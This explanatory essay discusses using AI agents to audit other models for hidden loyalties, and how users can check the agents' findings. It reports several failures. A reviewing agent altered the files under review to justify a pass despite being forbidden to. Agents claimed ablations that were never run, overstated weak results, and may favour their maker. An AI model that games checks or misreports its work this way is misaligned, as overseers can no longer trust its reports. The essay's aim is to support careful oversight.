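*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), presented in August, may be the most capable system so far. The user states a research question, and separate agents propose hypotheses, run experiments, check the results and decide what to revise. They can draw on 32 standard methods and a database of 13,000 studies. Mechanist also runs some of the controls that newcomers forget. In a study of a DNA model, steering with a chosen feature raised the share of a certain protein structure from 43.8% to 56.6%. Mechanist also steered with a random feature, which gave 43.2%, and stopped increasing the strength when the sequences began to degrade.

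Wang and colleagues tested Mechanist on 16 recent papers. It received each paper's claim, but not the text or code, and had to design and run its own experiments. Three human experts graded its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis. Mechanist scored between 83% and 92% on these, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.8. On papers about safety, the topic closest to an audit, it scored only 67.4%, compared with 48.2% for Claude Code. The gap between the systems was smaller in AI judges' scores than in the experts', probably because the AI judges missed subtler errors. Wang and colleagues recommend that a person set the goals and criteria, even though Mechanist can run without a person.

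Agents can already beat experts at tasks where an objective test can score the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 find ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, out of a model. The agents' best methods worked better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't help. But public benchmarks measured the misbehaviour, and Chen and colleagues contrast this with tasks where only fallible human judgement can catch an agent's mistakes. Auditing a downloaded assistant for hidden loyalties is such a task, because no benchmark contains the right answer.

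It is also unclear whether agents benefit much from looking inside a model. According to Barez and colleagues, tools such as activation oracles have not yet given agents clear gains, which fits what happened to AuditBench's investigator. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures a tool by how much it helps an agent predict what a model will do, and warns that gains on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

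Newer models have overtaken the ones used in all these studies. HyVE's best results came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the memorisation study used the even older Claude Opus 4.1. In SAEScientist-Bench, agents with greater general ability tended to rank higher, with a rank correlation of 0.80, so Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which none of these studies tested, would probably do better.

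More capable agents may also be harder to check. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A user who reads such an agent's notes to see why it rejected a feature may learn less than they would from a weaker agent's notes.

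### Can the person who asked check the answer?

MechEvalAgent, which checks research projects against their code, agreed with human experts far less often when it could read only the written report. A person who reads only the report is similarly limited. But a reader without expertise could notice several of the failures in these studies if they could see the relevant number.

| What the agent did | What would have revealed it |
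|---|---|
| Submitted a "Portuguese" feature that responded more to English | The two readings side by side |
| Wrote that a result "strongly supports" its explanation, when the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance | The figure next to the conclusion, and the fact that a good circuit keeps nearly 100% |
| Calculated a measure on only the first 20 examples without saying so | The number of examples used |
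| Described a model's task without loading the model | A record of the code that ran |
| Called a reading of 70.25 negligible | The feature's readings on texts with real symptoms |
| Tested only part of its own hypothesis | A reader who knows what the test can show |

Bai and colleagues found the second and third of these in their review of interpretability projects. A non-specialist could ask the agent to put such figures at the top of every report, beside the readings for a control. The last row can't be handled this way, because someone has to notice that switching off a neuron doesn't test whether it combines information. A user who could do that reliably would need the agent less.

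A second agent can take over some of the checking. MechEvalAgent usually reviewed another agent's project in under 30 minutes, much faster than the human experts. But the reviewing agent also needs supervision. In early runs, it sometimes changed the files under review to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access to files. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan, who worked on MechEvalAgent, adds that agents sometimes claim to have run ablations that don't appear in the code, and that tools for evaluating the reviewing agents don't exist yet.

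The user can also test the agent before trusting it by running a small auditing game. Someone else prepares five models, some with a planted preference and some harmless, and the agent tries to tell which are which. An agent that guessed would get all five right about once in 32 attempts. An agent that passes might still miss a subtler loyalty, but if it accuses two harmless models, the user has good reason not to publish its next accusation.

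### An agent with an interest in the verdict

The strongest agents come from companies that also make the assistants people want to audit. Finke and Casper found that some companies' models are more lenient toward the company that made them. Whether this bias affects audits is unknown, but an agent could be slightly too lenient with its maker's model, or too harsh on a rival's, without anyone intending it.

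Independent suppliers may not stay independent. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research That Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. The talks don't make Goodfire's free notebook tool less reliable, since anyone can read its code. A supplier's independence matters more when users see only the service's conclusions.

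Rerunning the agent's code protects against invented results, whoever made the agent. But every rerun uses the same prompts, so it won't reveal whether the agent chose convenient ones, such as by questioning Kimi K2 Thinking only in English. The user should therefore choose the languages, topics and competitors before the agent starts, and ask a second agent from a rival company what is missing from the list.

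It would also help if the user replaced the company names with "company 1" and "company 2" before an agent interprets the results, so that the agent doesn't know which verdict would favor its maker. Hiding whose model is under investigation is harder, because the files that come with a model usually include its name, and many assistants will say who made them when asked.

A user who doesn't want to depend on a closed service could choose an open model as the agent, such as Kimi K3, which had the best overall score in SAEScientist-Bench. Kimi K3 would be a poor choice for judging Kimi K2 Thinking, though, because Moonshot AI developed both.
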